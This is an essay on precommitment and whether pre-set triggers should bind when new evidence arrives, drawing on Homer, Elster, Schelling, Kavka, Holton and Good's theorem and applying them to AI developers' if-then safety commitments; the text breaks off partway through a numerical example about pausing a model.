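# Whether pre-set triggers should bind when new evidence arrives: precommitment in law and AI governance

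## What a pre-set trigger is and what can make it bind

A pre-set trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that links a stated condition to a stated response. The best-known example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) must sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. In the English text on Perseus, an online library of classical works, he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to bind him more tightly if he begs them to set him free. Then he stops their ears with wax. When the song begins, he frowns to signal that he wants to be released, and two of the men add more rope. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

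The rule worked because Odysseus had foreseen the song. Suppose the crew had then sighted a rock that he had not foreseen, in a channel that only he knew how to steer. His order made no exception for rocks, so the crew would have tied him tighter for shouting a warning, just as they would for begging under the influence of the song. This never happens in the poem. Homer puts the next danger, smoke and a great wave, after the crew have untied Odysseus and taken the wax out of their ears. There was also no rule for that stretch of water. In the lines that Seba.Health's *The Odyssey 12.46–60* reproduces, the sorceress Circe, who devised the mast plan, declines to tell Odysseus which of two courses to take next and leaves him to decide for himself.

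The Sirens make the imagined case harder because they offer knowledge. In the Perseus text they promise that the listener will leave "not only charmed, but wiser", and the literal version in UNCG's *Translations of the Sirens' Song (Odyssey 12.184-191)* has him sail on "knowing more". If the bound man claims to have learned something, the deaf crew cannot tell whether he has seen a rock or is repeating the song.

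People who write triggers for clinical trials, psychiatric care, public budgets and AI development know less than the people who will later apply them, but have some reason to distrust those people's judgement. Whether a trigger should still bind after people learn more depends on what counts as new evidence, who is fit to judge that evidence, whom the trigger binds, and what someone must show to have the trigger reconsidered.

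### Precommitment, and what it is not

A precommitment is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it harder to take, so that a later decision goes a chosen way. Ulysses did this when he had himself tied to the mast. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) sets out a stricter definition by the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a person commits herself at time 1 if her act leaves her, at time 2, with a proper subset of the options she would otherwise have had. The act must remove at least one option and add none. Elster adds that binding herself must be easier and take less effort than doing the right thing unaided at time 2.

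The broader definition also includes penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always means to save for retirement but always spends the money. She can join a scheme that deducts savings from her pay, charges her heavily for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Unlike Odysseus, who gave up the power to act on his temptation, she can still spend the money, but doing so no longer looks attractive.

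A plan removes nothing. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker who decides to walk home past a bar, the Sirens, where he knows his friends will call him in. The door stays open. Verbeek follows Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, in holding that the decision still carries weight: it rules the bar out of consideration, and it resists being reopened for as long as nothing new turns up. New information can be grounds for thinking again. So a plan comes with an answer to the problem of the rock, and a precommitment does not. (Another philosopher, Scott Shapiro, has argued that a genuine decision does take the other option away. Verbeek replies that weakness of will would then be very easy to cure, since one would only have to decide.)

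A prediction is even weaker. If Ulysses expects to give in at the door of the bar, he has a reason to take another road, but the expectation doesn't stop him from taking any road, and he can revise it without penalty.

Promises and threats involve other people, and the economist Thomas Schelling studied both as ways to gain by restricting one's own choices. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) defined a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. The other party can release the promiser, but without that consent the promise stands, even if the promiser changes their mind. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, gives the example of someone who has promised to pick up a friend and later decides that reading would be a better use of the afternoon.

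A threat, in Schelling's sense, is a pledge to do something one would not want to do either before or after the event, made to deter somebody. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, but once a threat fails, it no longer has a purpose and both sides would be glad to undo it. Triggers in medicine and AI safety mostly differ from threats because the response is meant to do some good when the time comes. Stopping a harmful drug trial, for example, protects patients whether or not anyone was deterred from anything. The arguments for and against carrying out the response therefore do not rest on credibility alone.

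A pre-set trigger may be only a plan. It becomes a precommitment when ignoring it carries a penalty or is impossible. Holding a trigger means carrying out its response as written, while reopening it means deciding again whether the response should follow.

### The five parts of a trigger

Any trigger has five parts, and Odysseus's order has all of them:

- The condition, which calls for the response: he begs for release.
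- The measurement, by which somebody finds out that the condition has come about: the crew cannot hear him, so they go by his face.
- The response: more rope.
- The person who decides that the condition is met: the crew, and not the man at the mast.
- The rule for changing the trigger: no changes within earshot of the Sirens, and an end to the whole arrangement afterwards.

Each part can fail separately. Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears could tell that they had passed out of earshot of the Sirens. This is a flaw in the measurement, even if the rest of the order was wise.

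Schelling thought that a threat should leave as little as possible to judgement. If nobody has defined its limits objectively, both parties will want to find that the limit has not quite been reached when it is time to carry out the threat. He cites an American agency that announced in 1950 that it would give more Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Few people found the plan believable, because the agency had not fixed the base figures and fixing them would take judgement, so no one could have checked afterwards whether any country had gained or lost.

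Schelling also saw that objectivity has a drawback, because the rule may have to attach to something visible that matters little in itself, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. With every such substitution, people measure something other than what they care about, and later evidence often concerns the difference. For example, it may show that a man carrying a gun was taking it to be repaired.

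Who decides whether a trigger's condition has been met matters as much as the trigger's wording. Someone who both judges the condition and controls the rule can escape the trigger by rewriting it or by declining to find that the condition has been met. Declining in effect reopens the trigger while appearing to follow it, and no one has to give reasons for a change.

### What makes a trigger bind

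Six things can make a trigger hard to ignore. From weakest to strongest, they are a stated intention, a reputation, a contract, a statute, a constitution, and the physical removal of the option.

A stated intention is easy to drop. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone accepts "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so words would be enough. Elsewhere a declaration needs something behind it, and the most available thing is reputation. Reputation works only in public, since an audience has to know both what someone pledged and what they then did. It also takes time to build. A person who keeps four promises gives others a reason to believe the fifth, but four threats that succeed leave no evidence that anyone would have carried them out. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a commentary on Schelling's later book, discusses this asymmetry. Like an untested threat, a trigger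 whose condition has never arisen gives its author no record of honouring it, even if it was published years ago.

A contract adds a penalty that a third party can enforce. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take the offer or leave it. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A contract moves the decision to someone else, and it binds as long as that person is hard to reach or has no reason to agree to a release.

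A legislature can release people from a commitment that is set by statute. Schelling describes American negotiators who can stand firm because the law constrains their position and Congress will evidently not reconvene in time to change it. The same statute would bind them less if Congress had more time, because Congress can repeal it by the same ordinary vote that passed it. A constitution prevents repeal by ordinary vote through entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. An amendment to the United States Constitution, for example, needs the approval of three quarters of the states.

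If the ability to override a trigger is physically removed, nobody can be persuaded to override it. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the manager from a robber's threats because the manager cannot open the door either.

The order is rough, since a company with a reputation to protect may fear disgrace more than a small contractual penalty, and a legislature in a hurry can repeal a statute within days. Many arrangements mix several kinds of binding. The ropes kept Odysseus from reaching the Sirens, but the crew could have untied him at any moment and were held back only by his earlier instructions and their belief that he had meant them.

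### Two ways to be wrong

Once a trigger's condition is met, people can make two opposite mistakes. They can stick to a trigger that new evidence has made outdated, as Ulysses's crew would if they tied him tighter when only he could steer past the rock. They can also reopen a trigger that should have held, as the crew would if they untied him because he looked so sure of himself.

Making a trigger more binding reduces the risk that someone will wrongly set it aside, but increases the risk that it will be followed when it shouldn't be. A time lock that stops a robber from opening a vault would also stop a manager who discovered that he had shut a clerk inside. No single level of binding is therefore right for every trigger. The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm, and on whether the later decision-maker is more likely to be better informed or under greater pressure.

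The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. Wrongful holding tends to have visible effects, such as a delayed product or an abandoned trial, while wrongful reopening is noticed only if the danger materialises. If the danger materialises one time in twenty, nineteen out of twenty wrongful reopenings will look like good judgement, and the people responsible will have some reason to feel confident about the next one. A fair assessment has to go by what the decision-maker knew at the time, not by the outcome.

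One remedy is an escape clause, a provision specifying when the commitment may be set aside and with what consequences. It lets the author plan for situations where keeping the commitment would be harmful, as well as for the temptation to break it. But, as Schelling warned about threats, a loophole that others can see makes the commitment less believable from the start.

### If-then commitments in AI

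Since 2023 several companies that build advanced AI models have set triggers for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards they require. Each framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. The developer makes an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model if it needs time to put Y in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by an international summit in France in 2025.

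Karnofsky's main example of a trigger is a model that could coach a malicious amateur well enough to give the amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In his notes, he suggests that "substantial" means above 10 percent, and that the amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no relevant expertise. If a model meets this condition, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone holding them could run without restrictions) so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot yet meet both requirements should neither release the model nor keep it.

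It is difficult to measure whether a model has reached the threshold. A direct test would be to give the model to a group of amateurs and see whether they produced the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers therefore test easier things, such as whether the model can answer questions about biology. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the threshold, but a good score doesn't establish that the model has reached it. The tests can also underestimate a model that would do better with different prompts or more tools, or overestimate one that has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by introducing the safeguards when the tests show that the model is near the threshold.

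In 2024 the companies made these decisions themselves. Two of them planned to involve the board or the wider staff in important decisions, and there was talk of outside audits. The commitments were voluntary, which puts them near the weak end of the scale, and Karnofsky did not expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities unless regulation eventually backed them. He also proposed an escape clause for the early versions that would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement came close to building more capable models. He warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A company that adopted such a commitment in 2024 could therefore be fairly sure that it would soon have to choose between keeping it and reopening it, with a rival's progress and its own new findings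 arriving at about the same time.

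## Reasons to bind a later decision

Whether a trigger should hold against new evidence depends partly on why people set it. People bind a later decision because they expect their preferences to change temporarily, because a plan that is best today will stop looking best once others have acted on it, or because someone else must be able to rely on the commitment or fear it. These reasons often occur together, but commitments made for each guard against a different kind of change, so new evidence may undermine one reason without affecting another.

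### Preferences that shift for a time

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses first orders them to keep him tied to the mast, then orders them to release him when he hears the Sirens' song. People normally follow the more recent order, so the crew need a reason to follow the earlier one.

Jon Elster's theory of self-binding explains why the man needs ropes in the first place. Elster (2009), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, recalls that he first tried to characterise the idea in the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), with examples from animal as well as human behaviour. (He later came to doubt how well it fits constitutions.) Applied to Verbeek's office worker, who has to walk home past a bar, the argument has four premises:

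1. He now prefers going home to drinking with his friends.
2. He expects that at the door of the bar he will prefer drinking.
3. People always choose what they prefer at the moment of choice.
4. Taking another road is easier than reaching the door and not going in.

So he should take another road. Premise 3 is the most doubtful. On Elster's definition, a person prefers one thing to another only if she chooses it when offered both, so no one can choose against a preference. Verbeek, following the economist Amartya Sen, objects that preferring and choosing are different. If so, people can sometimes resist what they want, and binding themselves in advance is only one way to carry out their plans.

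The four premises also don't establish that the earlier preference is better. Verbeek compares the office worker with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "totally yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark can foresee that his preferences will change, but he would be foolish to bind himself to lifelong chastity. Unlike the office worker, who has reason to distrust his judgement at the door, Mark has no reason to distrust the judgement he will have at sixteen.

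Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, describes a smoker with the same trouble. She would always rather give up soon than not give up, but whenever somebody offers her a cigarette, she would rather smoke it than resist. Holton traces the pattern to what the psychiatrist George Ainslie called hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. A simple version divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in hours. Suppose the drinks are worth 5 to the office worker and a good night's sleep is worth 10, but the sleep comes two hours after the drinks. Five hours ahead, the drinks count for 5/6, or about 0.8, and the sleep for 10/8, or 1.25, so he plans to go home. At the door, the drinks count for 5 and the sleep for 10/3, or about 3.3, so he goes in.

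He has learned nothing in those five hours. Both rewards are exactly what he thought they were, and only their distance has changed. This is the kind of change that Elster's argument gives him a reason to guard against. It gives him no reason to ignore a discovery. If his friends call out that Penelope, his wife, is inside waiting for him, he should go in, and he would have planned to go in if he had known. (His friends may be lying, of course, because they want him to come in.)

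### A plan that stops being best

A decision-maker whose preferences never change can still have a reason to bind a later decision. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best today but will not look best to the same decision-maker when the time comes to act. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this can happen even if everyone agrees on a fixed social objective and policymakers know what their actions will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this was, because the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no greedy ruler or conflicting goals.

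Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best response is to put up dams and levees. Some invented figures make the steps easier to follow:

- A family gains 10 by living on the plain instead of elsewhere.
- Without levees, a flood would do 50 of damage to each house.
- Levees cost the taxpayer 30 per house.

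A family that expects no levees stays away, since it would lose 40 by moving in. But once the house is there, it makes sense for the government to spend 30 on levees to prevent 50 of damage, and families can predict this. So they build, and the government protects them. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but society ends up 20 worse off per house than if the government had been unable to help.

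Kydland and Prescott put the point in a two-period model. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. X₁ and X₂ stand for the rules that describe how the public's decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until period 2 takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that chooses the whole plan at the start has to add another term to the left-hand side:

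(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the effect that expecting the later policy has on people's earlier decisions. In the flood plain example, π₂ is the levee and x₁ is the decision to build a house. The term is zero if expectations do not change those earlier decisions, or if the changes do not affect welfare. Otherwise the two governments choose differently, and the one that waits does worse.

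They found the same pattern in monetary policy. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government that sets policy anew each year is tempted to create slightly more inflation than people expect. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation, until the government can no longer surprise them. Inflation ends up too high, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

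The change in this case is that other people have already acted, so the government can no longer influence what they did. Everybody took the risk of flooding into account when they decided whether to build on a known flood plain, so a flood there is not new evidence. Suppose instead that an earthquake moves the river and water threatens a district where nobody had reason to expect it. The people there were not counting on a rescue when they built, and protecting them gives others little reason to build on the old flood plain, so the argument for the rule is not a reason to abandon them.

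Kydland and Prescott noted that a policy can depend on observable facts, and they suggested making rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations", perhaps by having Congress pass rules that take effect only after two years. They also wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them. But a flood will look like an emergency to the people caught in it. St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods sweeping away homes, where a strict rule against bailouts would leave innocent victims without help. If the government can decide after a flood whether it counts as an emergency, families will expect it to decide in their favour, and the rule will not deter them from living on the flood plain.

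### Commitments that others rely on or fear

Schelling's reason for binding oneself is that it can change what another person expects. Suppose one party would gain if a second took some step, but the second will take it only if it believes the first will respond in a certain way. If both know that the first party won't want to respond that way when the time comes, the second won't believe a mere assurance. A precommitment makes the assurance believable, and is worth making if the first party gains more from the second's step than it loses by giving up its freedom to choose later.

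Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free he would have good reason to talk. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. Nobody's preferences change in this example. The prisoner knows from the start that he will want to go to the police, and he binds himself because the kidnapper knows it too.

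Now suppose that after his release the prisoner learns that the kidnapper is holding a child. The need for credibility made the commitment worth making, but it doesn't follow that keeping it matters more than the child. The prisoner may decide to go to the police and accept exposure.

Threats raise the problem more sharply, because carrying one out may do no good in itself. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, discusses rules that let police officers shoot a fleeing suspect after a warning. The version the United States Supreme Court has accepted requires probable cause to believe the suspect is dangerous to others. Finkelstein argues that killing someone presumed innocent merely to stop him from fleeing is excessive in itself. Yet an officer may legitimately threaten to do it, and in at least some cases it seems acceptable to follow through. But suppose the officer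 realises that the suspect is deaf and never heard the warning. The threat could not have influenced him, and sparing him would hardly encourage suspects who can hear to flee.

The exception does little to weaken the warning's credibility because other people can see why it applies. If officers could also hold fire whenever they privately judged they had good reason, suspects would have more cause to doubt the warning. So the need for credibility limits which exceptions a commitment can contain, but it does not rule out those that the other side can check.

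A single commitment may serve several purposes. A worker who locks up her retirement savings and then pledges the account as security for a loan has protected herself from temptation and given her lender something to rely on. If she falls seriously ill and needs the money for treatment, temptation is no longer a reason to keep the account locked, but the lender's claim still is. She can ask the lender to release the account, which she cannot ask of her earlier self.

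### The toxin puzzle and the case for choosing afresh

None of this settles what someone should do if they can still break the commitment and keeping it now looks worse than abandoning it. David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, describes this problem as a paradox of deterrence. The best way to prevent some harm may be to form a genuine intention to retaliate, but if the harm happens anyway, retaliating may only add useless harm. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, found the same tension in a case with no enemy and no uncertainty.

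A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a painful day of illness but has no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention. If they do, the billionaire will pay them by ten in the morning, hours before they are due to drink the toxin, and they are then free to change their mind. The best outcome for them is the money without the illness. The next best is both, then neither, and the worst is the illness without the money.

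Almost anyone would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking the toxin cannot affect it. Somebody who realises this in advance will expect not to drink, and therefore doesn't intend to. In Kavka's story, a son who works as a strategist for the Pentagon proposes some precommitments, such as signing over all one's assets to a hated political party if one doesn't drink, or hiring a hitman. A daughter who is a lawyer then finds that the contract forbids such outside incentives, which leaves only the person's own decision. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control. People cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like, because an intention needs reasons for the action and there are none for drinking the toxin.

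On the simplest view, the person should choose again in the afternoon and pour the toxin away, since drinking it brings only a day of pain. Bratman has defended this view of the toxin case.

The strongest objection is that people known to reason like this do badly by their own standards. They don't get the million, and they also lose more ordinary opportunities. Holton describes two people who would each benefit if both did some onerous job for the other. One has to go first. If the second will decide afresh after he has been helped, he will see no reason to return the favour, and the first, foreseeing this, will not help him. The entry on dynamic choice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers similar problems, in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves those concerns badly.

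Defenders of Bratman's view can reply that the billionaire is paying for a kind of irrationality. It may be sensible to become someone who will drink the toxin pointlessly, just as it would be sensible to take a pill with that effect, but the drinking itself would still not be sensible. People who choose afresh can also use contracts, deposits and other binding devices to secure gains that their reasoning would otherwise lose them, and only the billionaire's rules prevent this here. These devices require resources, though, and they bind someone who has made a discovery as firmly as someone who is tempted.

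### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational person can often keep to a plan without external constraints. In the example of Verbeek's bar, a myopic chooser sets out for home and ends up inside. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes a longer road. McClennen's resolute chooser decides to walk past the bar and then does so because that was her plan. She gets home as surely as the sophisticated chooser, without the detour.

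Gauthier (1994) developed a related view in *Assure and Threaten*. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier holds that the aim of rational choice is for one's life to go as well as possible, and that the right way to deliberate is whatever way achieves this. That need not mean picking the best available action at every moment. But it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects the result to be worse than if one had never formed the intention. Gauthier therefore compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, rather than with breaking it now.

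On this test, drinking the toxin is rational, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Returning the favour is also rational, as long as the help was worth more than the job. Carrying out a failed threat is not, because someone who retaliates at a cost after their threat is ignored ends up worse off than if they had never made it.

The test also sets a demanding standard for new evidence. New facts release a person from a commitment only if they outweigh everything the commitment gained. Suppose the toxin turns out to cause a week of illness. Someone who would still rather have the million and a bad week than neither should drink it, even though the illness is worse than expected and drinking can no longer earn them anything. If the toxin turns out to be fatal, they should refuse.

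Critics object that by the afternoon the drinker already has the money. She is comparing her position with never having made the deal, which is no longer an option, but she can still avoid the illness by not drinking. Bratman adds that a decision cannot create a reason by itself, because then anyone could give themselves a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it. Gauthier replies that critics should judge ways of deliberating rather than single actions, and that people who stick to worthwhile plans have better lives. This reply is persuasive where such cases recur and other people can tell what kind of person they are dealing with. It is weaker for a single secret decision, which is close to the situation in the toxin puzzle.

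### When a resolution may be reconsidered

Holton tries to preserve part of each side's view by separating two steps that people tend to confuse. Reconsidering a resolution means reopening the question, and revising it means changing the answer. He thinks that someone who reconsiders whether to drink the toxin should conclude that there is no point in drinking it. It is harder to say whether reconsidering is rational. The money has arrived, so the intention no longer has a purpose, which is normally a good reason to reconsider. But the wish to reconsider also comes from dread of the illness, which the resolution was meant to overcome.

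According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, it is irrational to reconsider a decision, conclude that revising it would be rational, and then not revise it, but it is not irrational to leave the question closed, even if reopening it would have changed one's mind. The notes also give an example that doesn't involve temptation. A ship's commander knows only that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. He could work out the exact position and fire a single missile, but he expects further attacks and needs the time for something else, so he decides to cover the whole arc with a barrage and turns his attention elsewhere. Whether it makes sense to give up better information in this way depends on how valuable the later evidence would be.

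Holton argues that a resolution gives a person a strong reason not to reconsider when prompted by the desire it was meant to defeat. This protection has limits. If someone resolves for a trivial reason to go without water for two days, and after one day the thirst is far worse than expected, carrying on would be stubborn. An agreement to return a favour no longer binds if something far more important comes up. And someone who becomes convinced that a resolution rested on a false premise does not show weakness of will by dropping it, even if the conviction is unreasonable, provided the conviction is not a rationalisation produced by temptation.

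In his later work, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do the thing and another not to be deflected from it. Alida Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the block on reconsidering may fail, because temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. Holton's earlier paper suggests a reply. It holds that leaving a question closed is mostly a matter of ingrained habit and effort, because someone who stops to decide whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. Holton compared willpower to a muscle, citing experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a puzzle afterwards. He warned that this research was not yet secure, and when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested the same idea in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect. Habit may still protect a resolution, but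 the muscle comparison is now a doubtful explanation of how it does so.

His proviso about rationalisation is a bigger difficulty for anyone who has to apply a trigger. To tell whether a new belief is an honest discovery or an excuse, a person has to examine it, which may reopen the question the resolution was meant to keep closed. Someone else could examine the belief instead.

### The Russian nobleman and his wife

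The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined such an arrangement in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016). A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

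The young man needs the last instruction because his wife made her promise to him, so his older self could otherwise release her from it. If she regards the older man as someone else, he cannot release her, and the young man who could have is gone.

The older landowner's change of mind is also not a passing temptation, because he may never be glad that he lost his land, whereas the office worker will be glad in the morning that he went home. If the older man is a different person from the young man, it is hard to see what right the young man had to give away the older man's inheritance. A defender of the promise can treat them as the same person and say that people may bind themselves over property they expect to receive, but then the older man is the person who received the promise, and he can release his wife from it.

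Suppose instead that he comes to her at fifty with evidence that peasants in the next district who received land outright lost it to moneylenders within a few years. He proposes to put the estates into a trust for his own peasants, and says he wants what he always wanted. His younger self told her to refuse any change of mind and made no exception for learning a better way to give. If the evidence is sound, refusing may defeat the ideals he asked her to protect. But a landowner who had lost those ideals might well bring her the same evidence, since he would keep control of the land through the trust.

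## When later evidence is worth more than a fixed rule

The landowner's younger self asked his wife not to look at his later evidence about the moneylenders. It is hard to see how reading it could leave her worse off, since she could still turn him down if it proved weak. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this point in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs properly can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. If Good's assumptions always held, nobody would gain by fixing a response in advance, so anyone who wants to bind a later decision has to say which assumption fails.

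### Why free evidence cannot hurt

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a horse race. Horses A and B run tomorrow, and a bet on either wins $1 or loses $2. The bettor thinks they are equally likely to win, so each bet would lose her 50 cents on average, and she does best not to bet. But she can first listen to an accurate weather forecast, which she thinks is equally likely to predict rain or sun. She gives A a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and B a 3/4 chance in sun. If she listens, she will bet on A if the forecast is rain and on B if it is sun, and her expected gain will be 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25 in either case.

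For the general proof, let A₁, A₂ and so on be the available acts and E₁, E₂ and so on the possible results of looking. EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of act Aⱼ for someone who has seen result Eₖ. Someone who chooses without looking can expect

maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ),

while someone who looks and then chooses can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the value of acting without looking at the evidence as the maximum of an average, and the value of looking first as the average of the maxima. A person who doesn't look has to pick one act for every result, whereas a person who looks can pick the best act for each. She could still pick the same act every time, so she can't do worse on average. She does strictly better unless one act is best whatever she sees.

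*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, gives a more everyday version of the argument. A government wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The tailored scheme does at least as well as any national regime in every state, so it does at least as well overall. A pre-set trigger is like the national regime because it prescribes the same response to every later discovery that its author did not write into the condition.

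*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) lists three earlier versions of Good's argument: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage. Hosiasson imagined a card drawn from a full pack and lying face down. It has a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. Someone who looks closely finds a mark on its back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both probabilities are correct on the evidence behind them, but the one that takes account of the mark is the better guide to a bet. Good added that consulting a record counts as making an observation, so people should also use evidence they already have, provided that consulting it takes almost no time or money. A committee that holds unread test results therefore has the same reason to read them as to order new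 tests.

The theorem concerns expectations, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single bet. True evidence can still mislead. Even if the bettor backs A in the rain and loses, she was right to listen to the evidence.

### What Good had to assume

Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker wants the same things before and after she looks at the evidence. The office worker at the door of the bar doesn't meet this condition, and even free information can harm someone like him. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) studied a person with time-inconsistent preferences who can learn for free how much a pleasure will damage her later, but cannot commit in advance to what she will consume or learn. They found that she may choose to stop learning.

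In an invented example, a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 5 now and does damage of either 8 or 16 later, with equal odds. A week ahead, she would rather refuse it in both cases. At the moment of choice, though, she counts future damage at half its value. If she doesn't know which figure is right, she compares 5 with 6, half the average damage, and refuses. If she learns that the damage is only 8, she compares 5 with 4, smokes, and ends up 3 worse off by her earlier standard. Learning that it is 16 changes nothing, because she refuses anyway. The free information therefore leaves her 1.5 worse off on average. In the equilibria with deliberate ignorance that Carrillo and Mariotti describe, none of the person's successive selves does worse than with full learning, and some do better. But if she could throw the cigarettes away first, that would protect her from the same weakness as staying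 ignorant does, and she could read the medical report safely.

Good also assumed that people process evidence properly. Neth points out that the proof also requires the decision-maker to be certain in advance that she will. Suppose the bettor thinks there is a probability q that she will misread the forecast and bet on the wrong horse. That bet returns 1/4 × $1 − 3/4 × $2, an average loss of $1.25, so listening is worth 0.25 − 1.5q dollars. If q is more than one in six, she should refuse to hear the forecast, even if she would have understood it perfectly. According to Ahmed and Salow, the economist John Geanakoplos traced failures of the theorem to wishful thinking, obstinacy, forgetfulness, lack of imagination and taking signals at face value. A review committee can have all of these problems.

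Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even for someone with none of these faults. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that points in one of 60 directions. An observer can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so she thinks the number is probably even when it is odd, and probably odd when it is even. If she were offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1, she would buy the losing one every time. The case depends on the disputed claim that people cannot always tell exactly what evidence they have, and on an instrument that misleads in a regular way. Someone who knew that a test behaved like this would do better to replace it than to bind everyone to ignore it.

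The evidence must also be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that gathering it has no downside, including lost time or opportunities. Neth remarks that a driver shouldn't think long before braking at a red light. Gathering evidence can also change what the options are worth. In Schwarz's example, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography until she finds out who the villain is.

Finally, Good's calculation holds only if looking at new evidence doesn't affect what other people do. It treats the houses on the flood plain as fixed, but families build there if they expect the government to judge each flood on its merits.

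These assumptions concern one person who both gathers the evidence and acts on it. Neth notes, as Good himself did in 1974, that the argument does not carry over to deciding whether someone else should learn more before acting. Whoever sets a trigger is usually making that kind of decision. She may trust the evidence and the later decision-maker's competence, and still expect him to use the evidence for ends she doesn't share.

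### A review that might be captured

We can calculate how much capture or cost it takes to outweigh the value of evidence. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

A developer's AI model has crossed a capability threshold, and the pre-set response is a pause. Given the crossing, the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.3. Proceeding with a dangerous model costs 100, and pausing a safe one costs 20 in lost benefits. Proceeding with a safe model and pausing a dangerous one cost nothing. The two fixed policies then cost, on average:

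- Always pause: 0.7 × 20 = 14.
- Always proceed: 0.3 × 100 = 30.

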